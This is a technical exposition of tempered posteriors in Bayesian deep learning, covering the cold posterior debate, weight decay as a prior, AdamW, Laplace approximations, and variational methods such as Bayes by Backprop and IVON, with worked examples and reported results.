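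Choosing T by predictive performance becomes ill-defined because a wide range of values perform almost equally well. If the best available model is miscalibrated, every tempered predictive distribution that converges to it is also miscalibrated, and McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering the likelihood is not enough to correct miscalibration caused by misspecification.

The plug-in prediction is still unsafe in small samples. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives three tails in its first three tosses 2.7% of the time, and the plug-in forecast then gives heads a probability of zero. Any T above zero would do better in that case. McLatchie and colleagues simulated a coin with a weakly informative prior and found that T still affected the predictions for some datasets of 100 tosses.

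### When the data choose the temperature

The fixed range for T is restrictive because analysts often tune T on the data, and the chosen value can drift as the sample grows. For T chosen this way, Ray and colleagues prove that the tempered posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance proportional to T/n, if T grows more slowly than n. If T grows as fast as n, this convergence can fail because the data never outweigh the prior.

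The condition for the posterior mean is stricter, because T has to grow more slowly than √n. The mean differs from the maximum-likelihood estimate by an amount of order T/n, which is negligible only if it is much smaller than the estimate's sampling error, of order 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, the sampling error is of order 0.01, and the shift in the mean is of order 0.001 at a temperature of 10 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1,000.

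Common tuning methods do cross these thresholds. Ray and colleagues fitted linear regressions to 1,000 simulated datasets at each of several sample sizes and chose T by Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the predictive probability of each observation when it is left out of the fit. When the model was correct, about half of the selected temperatures were effectively zero, and the rest grew roughly like n^0.63, faster than √n. This is expected when the score barely changes with T, because its maximum can then fall almost anywhere.

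When the model left out a relevant variable, the temperature T selected by cross-validation grew roughly in proportion to n. This is probably because the model fixed its noise variance at 1 when the real variance around its predictions was 2. It could then widen its predictions only through a wide posterior, and the posterior would add no width if T/n tended to zero. The large T therefore compensated for the wrong noise variance, but estimating that variance would be simpler.

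These theorems agree with the flatness result about prediction, but they also show that T still affects inferences about the parameters. In large samples, a 95% posterior interval for a regression coefficient is twice as wide at T = 4 as at T = 1, and adding observations does not change that ratio. The two posteriors can give almost identical predictions, so good predictions are weak evidence that the intervals have the right width.

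### Why the result does not cover neural networks

McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions of their analysis. Many different weight settings give a network the same predictions, so its posterior has no single θ* to concentrate on. They still suggest that the cold posterior effect is an instance of their phenomenon, and that weaker assumptions might be enough to show it. This seems doubtful for the networks that Wenzel and colleagues tested, where accuracy and cross-entropy improved substantially at T below 1/10 instead of staying flat as the temperature changed.

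A model with far more weights than data can behave quite differently from the coin. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues, 2026) solves such a case exactly in the limit of many dimensions. Its model generates data points on a sphere and has a full matrix of weights, with one row and one column per dimension. The number of training examples can stay fixed as the dimension grows. The paper uses a posterior temperature and a separate sampling temperature, which acts on the generated points. The posterior temperature applies to prior and likelihood together, so the posterior is cold when this temperature is below 1.

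With one training example and a weight-decay strength of 2 in the paper's units, its formulas give three regimes. When T is below 1/2, the weights align with the training example. Between 1/2 and 2, a range that includes the ordinary posterior, they do not align with it at all. Above 2, the generated points cluster around a random direction unrelated to the data. Temperature therefore determines whether this model learns anything. The paper also reports numerical evidence of tempered-posterior effects in standard generative models, so the reassuring results from the coin example cannot be extended to large networks without further argument.

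### A powered likelihood is not a network with rescaled logits

Raising class probabilities to the power 1/T looks much like dividing the logits by T, because both operations put exp(z/T) in the numerator. The difference is in the denominator. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the network's class probabilities for one input, then for class k

pₖ^(1/T) = S(w) × softmax(z/T)ₖ, where S(w) = Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The probabilities from a network with rescaled logits add up to one, but the powered probabilities add up to S(w), which ranged from 0.50 to 0.82 for the spam filter at T = 1/2. S(w) depends on the weights, so Bayes's rule does not cancel it.

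The spam filter shows how much this can matter. The last two columns compare its tempered posterior at T = 1/2 with the ordinary posterior of a filter whose logits are twice as large. Both use the same prior and the same four emails, three of which are spam.

| Weight w | Spam probability | S(w) | Spam probability, rescaled logits | Tempered posterior | Posterior, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
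| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.322 | 0.596 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.900 | 0.459 | 0.348 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.988 | 0.219 | 0.056 |

Tempering moves probability away from w = 0, while rescaling moves it closer. At w = 2.20, the rescaled filter gives spam a probability of 98.8%, so the one legitimate email greatly reduces the likelihood of that setting. The tempered posterior has an extra factor S(w) for each email. This factor is larger for settings that give more confident predictions, so it partly offsets the reduction.

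### Wilson and Izmailov against Wenzel and colleagues

The missing factor was central to a dispute in 2020. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that tempering is "not at odds with Bayesian principles", partly because a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of another model, whose likelihood is proportional to p(D | w)^(1/T). (They raise only the likelihood to a power, and call the result "cold" when T is below 1.) Wenzel and colleagues replied that this argument is wrong because it omits the factor S(w). Dividing by S(w) to get a genuine likelihood adds log S(w) to the loss for every training example and produces a different posterior.

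For classification, Wenzel and colleagues are right, as the table shows. Wilson and Izmailov's example is a regression with normal noise, where their claim holds, as the previous section showed. But they note that the two models make different predictions even though they have the same posterior. If the original noise variance is 1 and T is 0.1, the reinterpreted model has a noise variance of 0.1. Ignoring the posterior's width, a 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 either side of the mean in the original model and 0.62 in the reinterpreted one. Anyone who defends a tempered posterior as the ordinary posterior of the reinterpreted model should also predict with that model, but the usual practice is to predict with the original.

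Wenzel and colleagues found a way to make the claim hold for classification when T is at most 1. The powered probabilities then add up to no more than one, and an extra class can take the remaining probability. For the spam filter at w = 2.20 and T = 1/2, "spam" gets 0.81, "not spam" 0.01 and the extra class 0.18. These values form a valid likelihood over three outcomes, which equals the powered likelihood on the two real labels. Wenzel and colleagues reject this construction as "entirely non-Bayesian" because the modeller is certain that the extra class cannot occur.

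Kapoor and colleagues find an unobserved class less objectionable, but they mainly defend tempering by reading the power as a count of observations. At T = 1/10, the tempered likelihood is what the analyst would get after seeing the same label ten times for each image, and nobody disputes that this is a valid likelihood.

A simple example shows how the temperature changes the amount of label noise a model assumes. Suppose that, before seeing an image's label, every combination of class probabilities is equally plausible. With 100 classes and no tempering (T = 1), observing one label raises the expected probability of that class to only 2/101, about 2%. At T = 0.01, the label counts as if it had been observed a hundred times, and the expected probability becomes 101/200, or 50.5%. If annotators hardly ever mislabel the images, 50.5% is closer to what a well-informed person believes. The calculation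 is only a rough guide, because a prior over a network's weights does not make all class probabilities equally plausible. A prior that expects each training image to belong clearly to some class can give the same 50.5% without tempering.

This argument justifies the belief that the labels have little noise, but it justifies raising the likelihood to a power less well as a description of the data. The dataset contains one label per image, not ten independent labels. Treating one label as ten is a convenient way to express low label noise, but a prior or likelihood that specifies the noise level directly would be more explicit and would also specify how to make predictions.

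Wilson and Izmailov argue more generally that every neural network model is misspecified, so it would be surprising if T = 1 were the best setting. In their view, a tempered posterior reflects an honest belief that the model is wrong. They answer the complaint that T below 1 overcounts the data by saying that Bayesians already accept empirical Bayes, which uses the same data to set the prior and to update it. Wenzel and colleagues instead take better predictions at T below 1 as evidence of a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the inference that researchers should find and fix.

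Believing that a model is wrong isn't enough to determine whether to raise or lower T. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that theoretical results are easier to obtain for T above 1, which makes the posterior more spread out. Arguing for T below 1 requires a more specific belief, such as the one about clean labels. Wenzel and colleagues take the more useful approach of looking for specific faults, which are testable in a way that general "misspecification" is not.

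Wilson and Izmailov also give a computational reason for cooling. In practice, a prediction averages over perhaps ten sampled weight settings. If the posterior were a standard normal distribution in ten million dimensions, the average of ten independent draws would lie about 1,000 units from the mean. At T = 0.01, the distance would be about 100. A few draws from a colder posterior can therefore approximate some averages under the T = 1 posterior better than a few draws from the T = 1 posterior can. Cooling for this reason corrects for the small sample and is consistent with Bayes's rule.

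### The average of the losses and the loss of the average

At every temperature, the objective that these posteriors minimize contains the average loss of single weight settings, E_q[−log p(y | x, w)]. A Bayesian prediction averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so its loss is −log E_q[p(y | x, w)]. By Jensen's inequality, this loss is never larger than the average loss, and the two are equal only if all weight settings drawn from q give the label the same probability.

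In the coin example at T = 1, if the next toss is heads, the average loss of the sampled settings is 0.427 and the loss of their averaged forecast is 0.405. The gap of 0.022 grows to 0.146 at T = 10 and shrinks to 0.002 at T = 0.1. This gap is roughly the variance of the forecast probability divided by twice its squared mean, so it measures how much the sampled settings disagree. The Bayesian objective does not reward disagreement that lowers the loss of the averaged forecast.

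With a lot of data, this omission determines the result, because the KL term becomes negligible beside the total loss, and the loss averaged over q is lowest when q puts all its probability on the single best setting. This is why the spam filter's forecast settled at 0.50 when the true rate was 60%. A fixed T affects how much data this takes but not the outcome.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the objective itself. With log loss, they choose the distribution q over weights that minimises

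−(1/n) Σᵢ log E_q[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + KL(q ‖ p)/n

The expectation is now inside the logarithm, so the objective scores the forecast that the user receives. Masegosa's bound and the PAC^m approach had already moved in this direction, using approximations. The general version allows any proper scoring rule and a weight on the score. In the notation used here, the main theorem allows T to grow roughly like √n.

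As emails accumulate in the spam filter, the new posterior approaches the distribution closest to the prior among those that forecast 0.60. This distribution puts probabilities of about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.13 on the three weights, so the posterior does not collapse. The posterior also avoids collapse in a regression experiment by McLatchie and colleagues, where one coefficient is 2 or −2 at random for each observation. No single value of the coefficient describes such data, but a mixture of two does, and their posterior represents both values. On test data, it also predicted better than a standard generalised posterior, as measured by a score based on a kernel distance between distributions.

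The theorem behind this shows that if the model is correct, the new posterior predicts about as well as the standard one, and the difference shrinks to zero roughly as 1/√n. If some mixture of parameter settings predicts better than every single setting, the new posterior has strictly lower expected error than the standard one in large samples. Its predictions converge to the truth only if some mixture matches it exactly. The calibration guarantee needs the same condition, so without it a predictively oriented posterior can remain miscalibrated however much data there is.

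The new update also has drawbacks. It is not coherent in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues, because the new posterior cannot be computed from the old posterior and a new observation alone. Probabilities over weights also change meaning. McLatchie and colleagues describe the probability of each weight setting as reflecting the fraction of the data that it explains best, and they expect the posterior to concentrate on a single setting when the model is correct.

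That expectation depends on different distributions over weights producing different forecasts, but in the spam filter they can produce the same one. If the true rate were 75%, w = 1.10 would be exactly right, but a mixture of w = 0 and w = 2.20 can also forecast 0.75. The predictively oriented posterior would settle at probabilities of about 0.27, 0.28 and 0.45 on w = 0, 1.10 and 2.20, leaving less than a third on the correct weight. The forecast would match the true rate, but the spread over weights would reveal almost nothing about which weight is true.

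## Cross-entropy with weight decay as a posterior mode

Developers often train a classifier by minimising the mean cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

J(w) = L(w) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is called the "L2 penalty", or "weight decay" because in plain gradient descent it shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step. At every temperature, the weights that minimise J are exactly the MAP estimate under a normal prior, with a different prior for each temperature.

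### Matching the penalty to a prior

Multiplying J by n/T does not move its minimum. The first term becomes −(1/T) log p(D | w), the negative logarithm of the tempered likelihood, and the second becomes (nλ/2T) ‖w‖². If the prior makes each weight an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ², then −log p(w) is ‖w‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The two penalties are equal when

σ² = T/(nλ)

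With this prior, the weights that minimize J also maximize the tempered posterior. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) derives the case T = 1, where the prior variance is 1/(nλ). For 50,000 training examples and λ = 0.0005, nλ is 25, so the prior has a variance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Other penalties correspond to other priors. For example, *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) notes that a penalty on the absolute values of the weights corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. The match between loss and posterior also assumes that L is the cross-entropy of n independent labels, and both data augmentation and label smoothing change that.

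The trained weights depend on T and σ² only through the ratio T/σ², which is 25 in this example. A temperature of T = 1 and a prior standard deviation of σ = 0.2 give the same minimum as T = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, or T = 25 and σ = 1. Tuning λ on held-out data therefore selects only the ratio. Someone with independent reasons to believe that σ = 1 could deduce that T = 25, but hardly anyone has such reasons for a network's weights.

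Cooling a posterior does not move its peak, so λ gives no information about the temperature of a cold posterior. For example, λ = 0.0005 corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.2 before cooling, whatever the temperature T. The cold posterior effect therefore concerns averages over many sampled weight settings, and no experiment on a single trained network could have revealed it.

### Mean loss and summed loss

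Using the mean loss instead of the total, so that exp(−L(w)) is the likelihood, is tempering with T = n. The matching prior in the example then has a standard deviation of 1/√λ, or about 45, instead of 0.2.

Some papers sum the loss over examples and others average it. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) derives the MAP objective from the summed cross-entropy, so its penalty coefficient is 1/σ², with no factor of N. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) averages the loss over N examples and equates a weight decay of λ with a prior variance of 1/λ. This variance is correct at T = N, but under Bayes's rule (T = 1) it is 1/(Nλ).

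The mistake is easy to miss because it does not change the minimum, but it matters when calculating the width of the posterior or comparing datasets of different sizes. If λ stays at 0.0005 while the training set grows from 50,000 to 500,000 examples, the prior standard deviation at T = 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.063. The prior stays the same only if λ falls in proportion to 1/n.

### A single weight setting as a limit

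A single weight setting cannot minimise the variational objective (expected total loss plus T times the KL divergence from the prior) at any T above zero, because the KL divergence from a point to a continuous prior is infinite. To see how this happens, let q be a normal distribution with standard deviation s around the setting w, for a network with d weights:

KL(q ‖ p) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + d [ log(σ/s) − 1/2 + s²/(2σ²) ]

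The first term is weight decay, and the second grows without limit as s shrinks toward zero. For a million weights and σ = 0.2, the second term is about 2.5 million when s = 0.01 and 4.8 million when s = 0.001.

The objective yields a point estimate only in the limit as T goes to zero, and the prior must narrow at the same time, with σ² = T/(nλ), to preserve the weight decay. T times the first term then stays at (nλ/2) ‖w‖². The best s shrinks in proportion to √T, as σ does, so the bracket approaches a constant and T times the second term goes to zero. This leaves n J(w), the ordinary training objective. If σ stayed fixed, the weight decay would also vanish, leaving maximum likelihood.

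Another way to keep the objective finite is to fix s in advance. The bracket is then constant and does not affect training, and the objective becomes weight decay plus the average loss over weights with random noise added. For small s, the noise raises the total loss by about s²/2 times the sum of its second derivatives, so training favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. This is a valid variational objective, but s does not depend on the data, so the width of a narrow normal distribution placed around a trained network is the modeller's assumption about the uncertainty, not an estimate of it.

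### The peak depends on the coordinates

A posterior assigns the same probability to a set of networks however we parameterize them, but the location of its peak can change. With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads and seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior density peaks at 0.700. If we use the logit of that probability instead, the density gains a factor that accounts for the change of scale, and it peaks at a probability of 0.667. At T = 0.1 the peaks are at 0.700 and 0.696, because the posterior is narrower and the factor shifts its peak less.

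Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, point out that a suitable change of coordinates can put the posterior's peak at any weight setting. They investigate looking for the most probable function instead of the most probable weights. Their objective subtracts, from the usual log posterior, half the log determinant of a matrix that measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. This objective does not depend on how the network is parametrised, but it depends on which inputs the analyst uses to compare functions. It also has trivial solutions with infinite density, since the determinant is zero wherever some change to the weights leaves every output the same. In their experiments with a scalable approximation, ordinary MAP training was often as accurate, although the approximation tended to improve calibration.

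Trained weights can be called the posterior mode in the coordinates the code uses, but not the most probable network, because changing the coordinates can move the mode. Averages over the posterior avoid this problem because they do not depend on the coordinates.

### AdamW and decoupled weight decay

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed AdamW, which shrinks all weights by the same fraction in a separate step. AdamW reduced test error on image classification by about 15% in relative terms. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), it is now the default optimiser in many frameworks, often with a weight decay coefficient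 of λ = 0.01.

For plain stochastic gradient descent, the separate step is equivalent to an L2 penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no L2 coefficient reproduces it when the optimiser rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts. Such an optimiser divides the gradient of weight i by a scale sᵢ, which is computed from gradients on the training data and changes at every step, so the decay does not correspond to any fixed prior. If sᵢ were constant, the decay would match a penalty of (λ/2) Σ sᵢwᵢ², which corresponds to a normal prior with variance T/(nλsᵢ) for each weight. This assumes that the code multiplies the decay by the learning rate, which is the PyTorch convention according to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026). With n = 50,000, λ = 0.01 and T = 1, a constant scale of 0.01 would give a prior standard deviation of 0.45, and a scale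 of 0.0001 would give 4.5.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW uses the whole training set at each step and converges, it reaches a stationary point of the unpenalised loss within the box where every weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. The theorem assumes a non-increasing learning rate whose sum over all steps is infinite, and a condition on Adam's two averaging constants. If the point is a minimum, it is a MAP estimate under a different prior, uniform on the box, at any temperature. At λ = 0.01, each weight can lie anywhere from −100 to 100.

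Real training runs may be too short for this limit to apply. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, decay alone would take 100,000 steps to shrink the initial weights to 37% of their size. The result also depends on the optimiser. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that for Muon, another recent optimiser, decoupled decay limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix instead of the individual weights.

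Chen and colleagues also tested a form of decay that does not correspond to a prior. It shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's update is already moving that weight towards zero. Their analysis shows that the method settles at stationary points of the original loss, and that decay only influences which one it reaches. In language models with 338 million to 2 billion parameters, this generally gave a lower validation loss than ordinary decoupled decay, so weight decay can evidently be useful without being the gradient of a log prior.

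Loshchilov and Hutter offer another Bayesian interpretation, which they credit to Laurence Aitchison. It treats training as tracking a moving target, because the best value of one weight changes as the others change. Decoupled decay then corresponds to assuming that the target drifts towards zero between steps. That assumption is a coherent belief about the course of training, but it is not a prior over the weights before seeing any data.

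### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain layers that rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights that feed into such a layer by the same positive number leaves the network's output unchanged. Shrinking these weights therefore always lowers the L2 penalty without changing the cross-entropy. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) proves that J has no minimum as a result. The posterior has no mode either, since its density keeps rising as these weights approach zero, where the network's output is undefined.

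The posterior still exists, and almost none of its mass lies near zero. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2, a group of 10,000 weights has a length very close to 20. Only the direction of this vector affects the predictions, and the prior on directions is uniform whatever σ is, so for these weights λ does not affect the prior on functions.

Weight decay still affects training in such networks by changing the effective learning rate. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that a gradient step with learning rate η changes the direction of the weights as if the rate were η/‖w‖². Without decay, the weights can keep growing, which slows learning towards a halt. Stronger decay keeps the weights small and the effective steps large. In experiments on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the best learning rate for gradient descent was inversely proportional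 to λ. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to a length of 1 after every update, the effect of λ almost disappeared. The MAP interpretation applies only to weights whose scale affects the output, such as those in a final layer with no normalisation after it.

### Stopping before the minimum

Antorán and colleagues remark that developers almost never train networks to convergence, and often use a validation score to decide when to stop. The trained weights are then not a mode, even when J has one. Minibatch noise also keeps the weights moving around a minimum.

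Stopping early sometimes resembles a stronger prior. For a quadratic loss without weight decay, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh in a direction where the loss has second derivative h. After 100 steps with η = 0.1, 90% of the initial distance remains if h = 0.01, but only 0.003% if h = 1. A normal prior centred on the initial weights would have the same effect if its penalty coefficient were 0.095 where h = 0.01 and 0.00003 where h = 1. But this "prior" has a random centre, and its width depends on the training data through h. The loss still defines a posterior, and the trained network has high density under it, but the network's location depends partly on where training began and how long it lasted.

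### Adding a spread with the Laplace approximation

The softmax output of a trained network describes label noise under one setting of the weights. It does not include uncertainty about the weights themselves, so a network could predict a probability of 0.62 whether it was trained on four emails or four million.

A Laplace approximation adds that spread after training. It replaces J near the trained weights ŵ with a quadratic function that has the same curvature. Multiplying by −n/T and exponentiating gives a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance

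Σ = (T/n) (H + λI)⁻¹

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the mean cross-entropy at ŵ and I is the identity matrix. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. If λ stays fixed, the temperature multiplies the whole covariance. If the prior variance σ² stays fixed instead, the equivalent form (nH/T + I/σ²)⁻¹ shows that T scales only the contribution of the data, and the variance in a completely flat direction stays at σ². In that case λ, and with it the mode, has to change with T.

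Suppose the spam filter's weight can take any value. With four emails, three of them spam, and λ = 0.25, J has its minimum at w = 0.505, where the predicted probability of spam is 0.624. The Laplace approximation gives very different posteriors around this one trained weight.

| T | Prior standard deviation | Posterior standard deviation | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.622 |
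| 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.611 |
| 4 (mean loss used as the sum) | 2.00 | 1.44 | 0.590 |

For a large network, H is too big to store, so it must itself be approximated. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* finds that a single minibatch tends to exaggerate the steepest curvature. With a weak prior, this badly damaged the Laplace predictions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Computing the directions on one minibatch and the curvature along them on another gave results close to those from all 40,000 training images.

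The method also shares the mode's weaknesses. In a small regression example by Antorán and colleagues, the error bars for a network that had not converged were wider than the spread of the targets. To fix this, they replace the network with its linear approximation around ŵ, whose penalised loss always has a minimum, and use that minimum to set the prior variance. In networks with normalisation layers, the error bars can depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights unless each normalised group has its own prior variance.

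In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) deliberately use the mean loss, which sets T = n. They vary the weights only along the few directions of greatest curvature, adding directions until 90% intervals cover 90% of held-out measurements. For a network with 2,701 weights and 50 training points, this took two directions at T = n and 31 at T = 1. With 1,000 points, it took 43 at T = 1. However, their intervals appear to include only the spread over weights, while the measurements also contain noise. Under Bayes's rule, the spread over weights should shrink as data accumulate and the noise should account for the remaining error, so this comparison is weak evidence against T = 1.

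Their classification experiment shows a drawback of the higher temperature. They applied both versions to a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. With the trained weights alone, 8,692 of 10,000 strings described valid molecules. When they sampled weights along three directions, 8,732 strings were valid at T = 1 and 4,435 at T = n.

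## Training a distribution over weights with a KL penalty

A Laplace approximation adds a spread to the weights after training has fixed them. Developers can also train the spread by giving each weight its own mean and standard deviation and adjusting both to lower the expected total loss plus T times the KL divergence from the prior. At T = 1, this objective is the negative ELBO.

### From description length to Bayes by Backprop

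Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed this objective for neural networks in 1993 and justified it by description length. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the training labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender transmits the weights, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the labels. With a suitable code, the average message length is E_q[−log p(D | w)] for the labels and KL(q ‖ p) for the weights, so less precise weights need a shorter message. For the spam filter's four emails, sending the labels without a model takes 4 bits. With the posterior as q, the weights take 0.04 bits and the labels 3.68, and no other q has a lower total.

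Alex Graves returned to the objective in 2011 and split it across minibatches, so that ordinary gradient descent could handle it. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* then removed a bias from Graves's gradients and allowed priors other than the normal distribution. The resulting algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores a mean m and a standard deviation s for each weight, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random number ε from a standard normal distribution for every weight.
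2. Set each weight to w = m + sε.
3. Run the network with these weights on a minibatch and add up the cross-entropy.
4. Add the minibatch's share of the KL term, estimated from the same draw as log q(w) − log p(w).
5. Compute the gradients by backpropagation and update every m and s. (The code stores s as log(1 + exp(ρ)) and updates ρ, which keeps s positive.)

Ordinary training already computes the gradient g of the cross-entropy with respect to w. The gradient for m is also g, and the gradient for s is gε, so the extra work is small, although the number of trained parameters doubles. A single value of gε is very noisy. Averaged over many draws, it equals s times the average curvature of the loss, so the cross-entropy narrows a weight's distribution where the loss curves steeply. The KL term widens it towards the prior. For a normal prior with standard deviation σ, the two effects balance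 when

1/s² = H/T + 1/σ²

where H is the second derivative of the total loss with respect to that weight, averaged over q. This is the Laplace formula from the previous section applied to one weight at a time, with the curvature averaged over the distribution instead of measured at its centre.

The minibatch's share of the KL term is easy to get wrong. If one pass through the data takes B minibatches and the code sums the loss within each, Graves's rule gives each minibatch 1/B of the KL divergence. Code that adds the whole divergence to every minibatch's loss sets T to B, which is 400 for 50,000 examples in batches of 125. The shares can be unequal, and T remains 1 over a full pass as long as they add up to one. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* reports good results from giving about half of the divergence to the first minibatch, a quarter to the next, and so on.

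The paper also reports that learning the prior's parameters during training gave worse results. The prior has few parameters and the posterior has many, so the prior quickly adapts to the poor initial weights, and the KL penalty then grows as the posterior moves away from them.

### The weight on the KL term is a temperature

Many later papers multiply the KL term by a number λ, which is the temperature T in the objective above. The target is then a tempered posterior with the prior unchanged. Within a restricted family, the minimiser is the member with the smallest KL divergence to that tempered posterior.

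Wenzel et al. collected the values of λ from Zhang et al. (2018), Bae et al. (2018), Osawa et al. (2019) and Ashukha et al. (2020).

| Paper | KL weight λ, equal to T | Times each label counts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and coauthors (2018) | 1/2 and 1/10 | 2 and 10 |
| Bae and coauthors (2018) | tuned, value not given | not given |
| Osawa and coauthors (2019) | 1/5 and 1/10 | 5 and 10 |
| Ashukha and coauthors (2020) | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 100,000 |

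The values in the Osawa row come from data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. If training flips each image with probability one half, the method treats the dataset as twice as large. Swaroop, a coauthor of the method, explains this reasoning in *Natural-Gradient Variational Inference 2* (2021) and calls it a heuristic without a rigorous basis. A flipped photograph contains much less new information than a new photograph. The method also starts training with a KL weight of 0.1 and raises it to 1 within the first few steps, but this only helps training to start and does not affect the final objective.

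Wenzel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1. The table suggests that researchers had been lowering the temperature for years, often without presenting it as a departure from Bayes's rule.

### IVON and training at T = 1

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, argue that a better optimiser removes much of the problem. Their method, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), also draws w = m + sε at each step. It divides the product gε by s, which gives a noisy estimate of the curvature, and keeps a running average h of these estimates. It then uses h twice: to scale the step for the mean, much as Adam scales its steps, and to set the spread:

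s = 1 / √(k(h + δ))

Here δ is the weight decay and k is called the effective sample size. (The IVON papers write k as λ, but this λ multiplies the loss instead of the KL term, so a large value means a low temperature.) With n training examples and a mean loss, T = n/k.

For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Shen and colleagues set k to the number of photographs, so T is 1. With their weight decay of 0.00005, the prior standard deviation is 0.125. They also used T = 1 for smaller image datasets and values close to 1 in most other experiments. When fine-tuning on very small datasets, they found that a larger k, and so a lower temperature, could improve results and stabilise training.

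Their comparison on CIFAR-10 includes Bayes by Backprop, also at T = 1. All the networks have the same design, with 20 layers.

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| IVON, 64 weight samples | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Five gradient-descent networks, averaged | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
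| Five IVON runs, averaged | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Bayes by Backprop and IVON use the same kind of distribution at the same temperature, so the gap in their results probably comes from the optimisation. Weak results from early variational methods at T = 1 are therefore poor evidence against the T = 1 posterior. Averaging five networks trained by gradient descent, which needs no KL term, gives better accuracy and log loss than a single IVON run, but averaging five IVON runs does better than either on both measures.

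On ImageNet, a 50-layer network trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy, against 76.6% for stochastic gradient descent and 75.2% for AdamW. A single network using only the mean weights reached 77.3%, so most of the gain does not depend on averaging predictions. Averaging improved calibration more than accuracy, reducing expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.035 to 0.022. On CIFAR-100, it cut the log loss of an 18-layer network from 1.284 to 0.912. But for a small network on TinyImageNet, averaging raised ECE from 0.020 to 0.060.

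IVON also achieved lower perplexity than AdamW when used to train versions of the language model GPT-2 from scratch. At 773 million parameters, validation perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy per token) was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a difference of about 0.03 in cross-entropy. At 355 million parameters, the gain was similar, but training took 44.7 hours with IVON and 37.5 with AdamW. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) further lowered the perplexity of a 125-million-parameter version by correcting the gradients during training, but tripling the batch size gave similar results for the same amount of computation.

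An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that compared each method with a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised chips. Such a comparison tests the approximation more directly than accuracy does. However, the winning entry was a mixture of five separately trained distributions, so the result is weaker evidence of how well a single one performs.

### The temperature in the largest experiments

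Larger experiments make the temperature harder to identify. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) fine-tuned two language models with about seven billion parameters each on roughly two million worked answers, with k = 10¹⁰. Counting answers as observations gives T = 0.0002. But the log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its tokens, so if the loss is a mean over tokens, n should be the number of tokens. The answers had at most 4,096 tokens each, or 8.2 billion in total, so T could be as high as 0.8. The same run could therefore be extremely cold or close to Bayes's rule, depending on whether an observation is an answer or a token.

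They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The loss in this stage is not a negative log-likelihood, so the update is generalised Bayes and no value of k corresponds to Bayes's rule. In their best method, the model wrote sixteen answers to each problem, four with each of four weight samples, so that the answers would differ more. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were 44.0% for one model and 46.9% for the other, compared with 43.0% and 45.4% using the standard method and AdamW. The results depended heavily on k. For the first model, the average was 44.0% at k = 10⁹ and 41.4% at k = 10¹⁰, and training collapsed at k = 10⁸.

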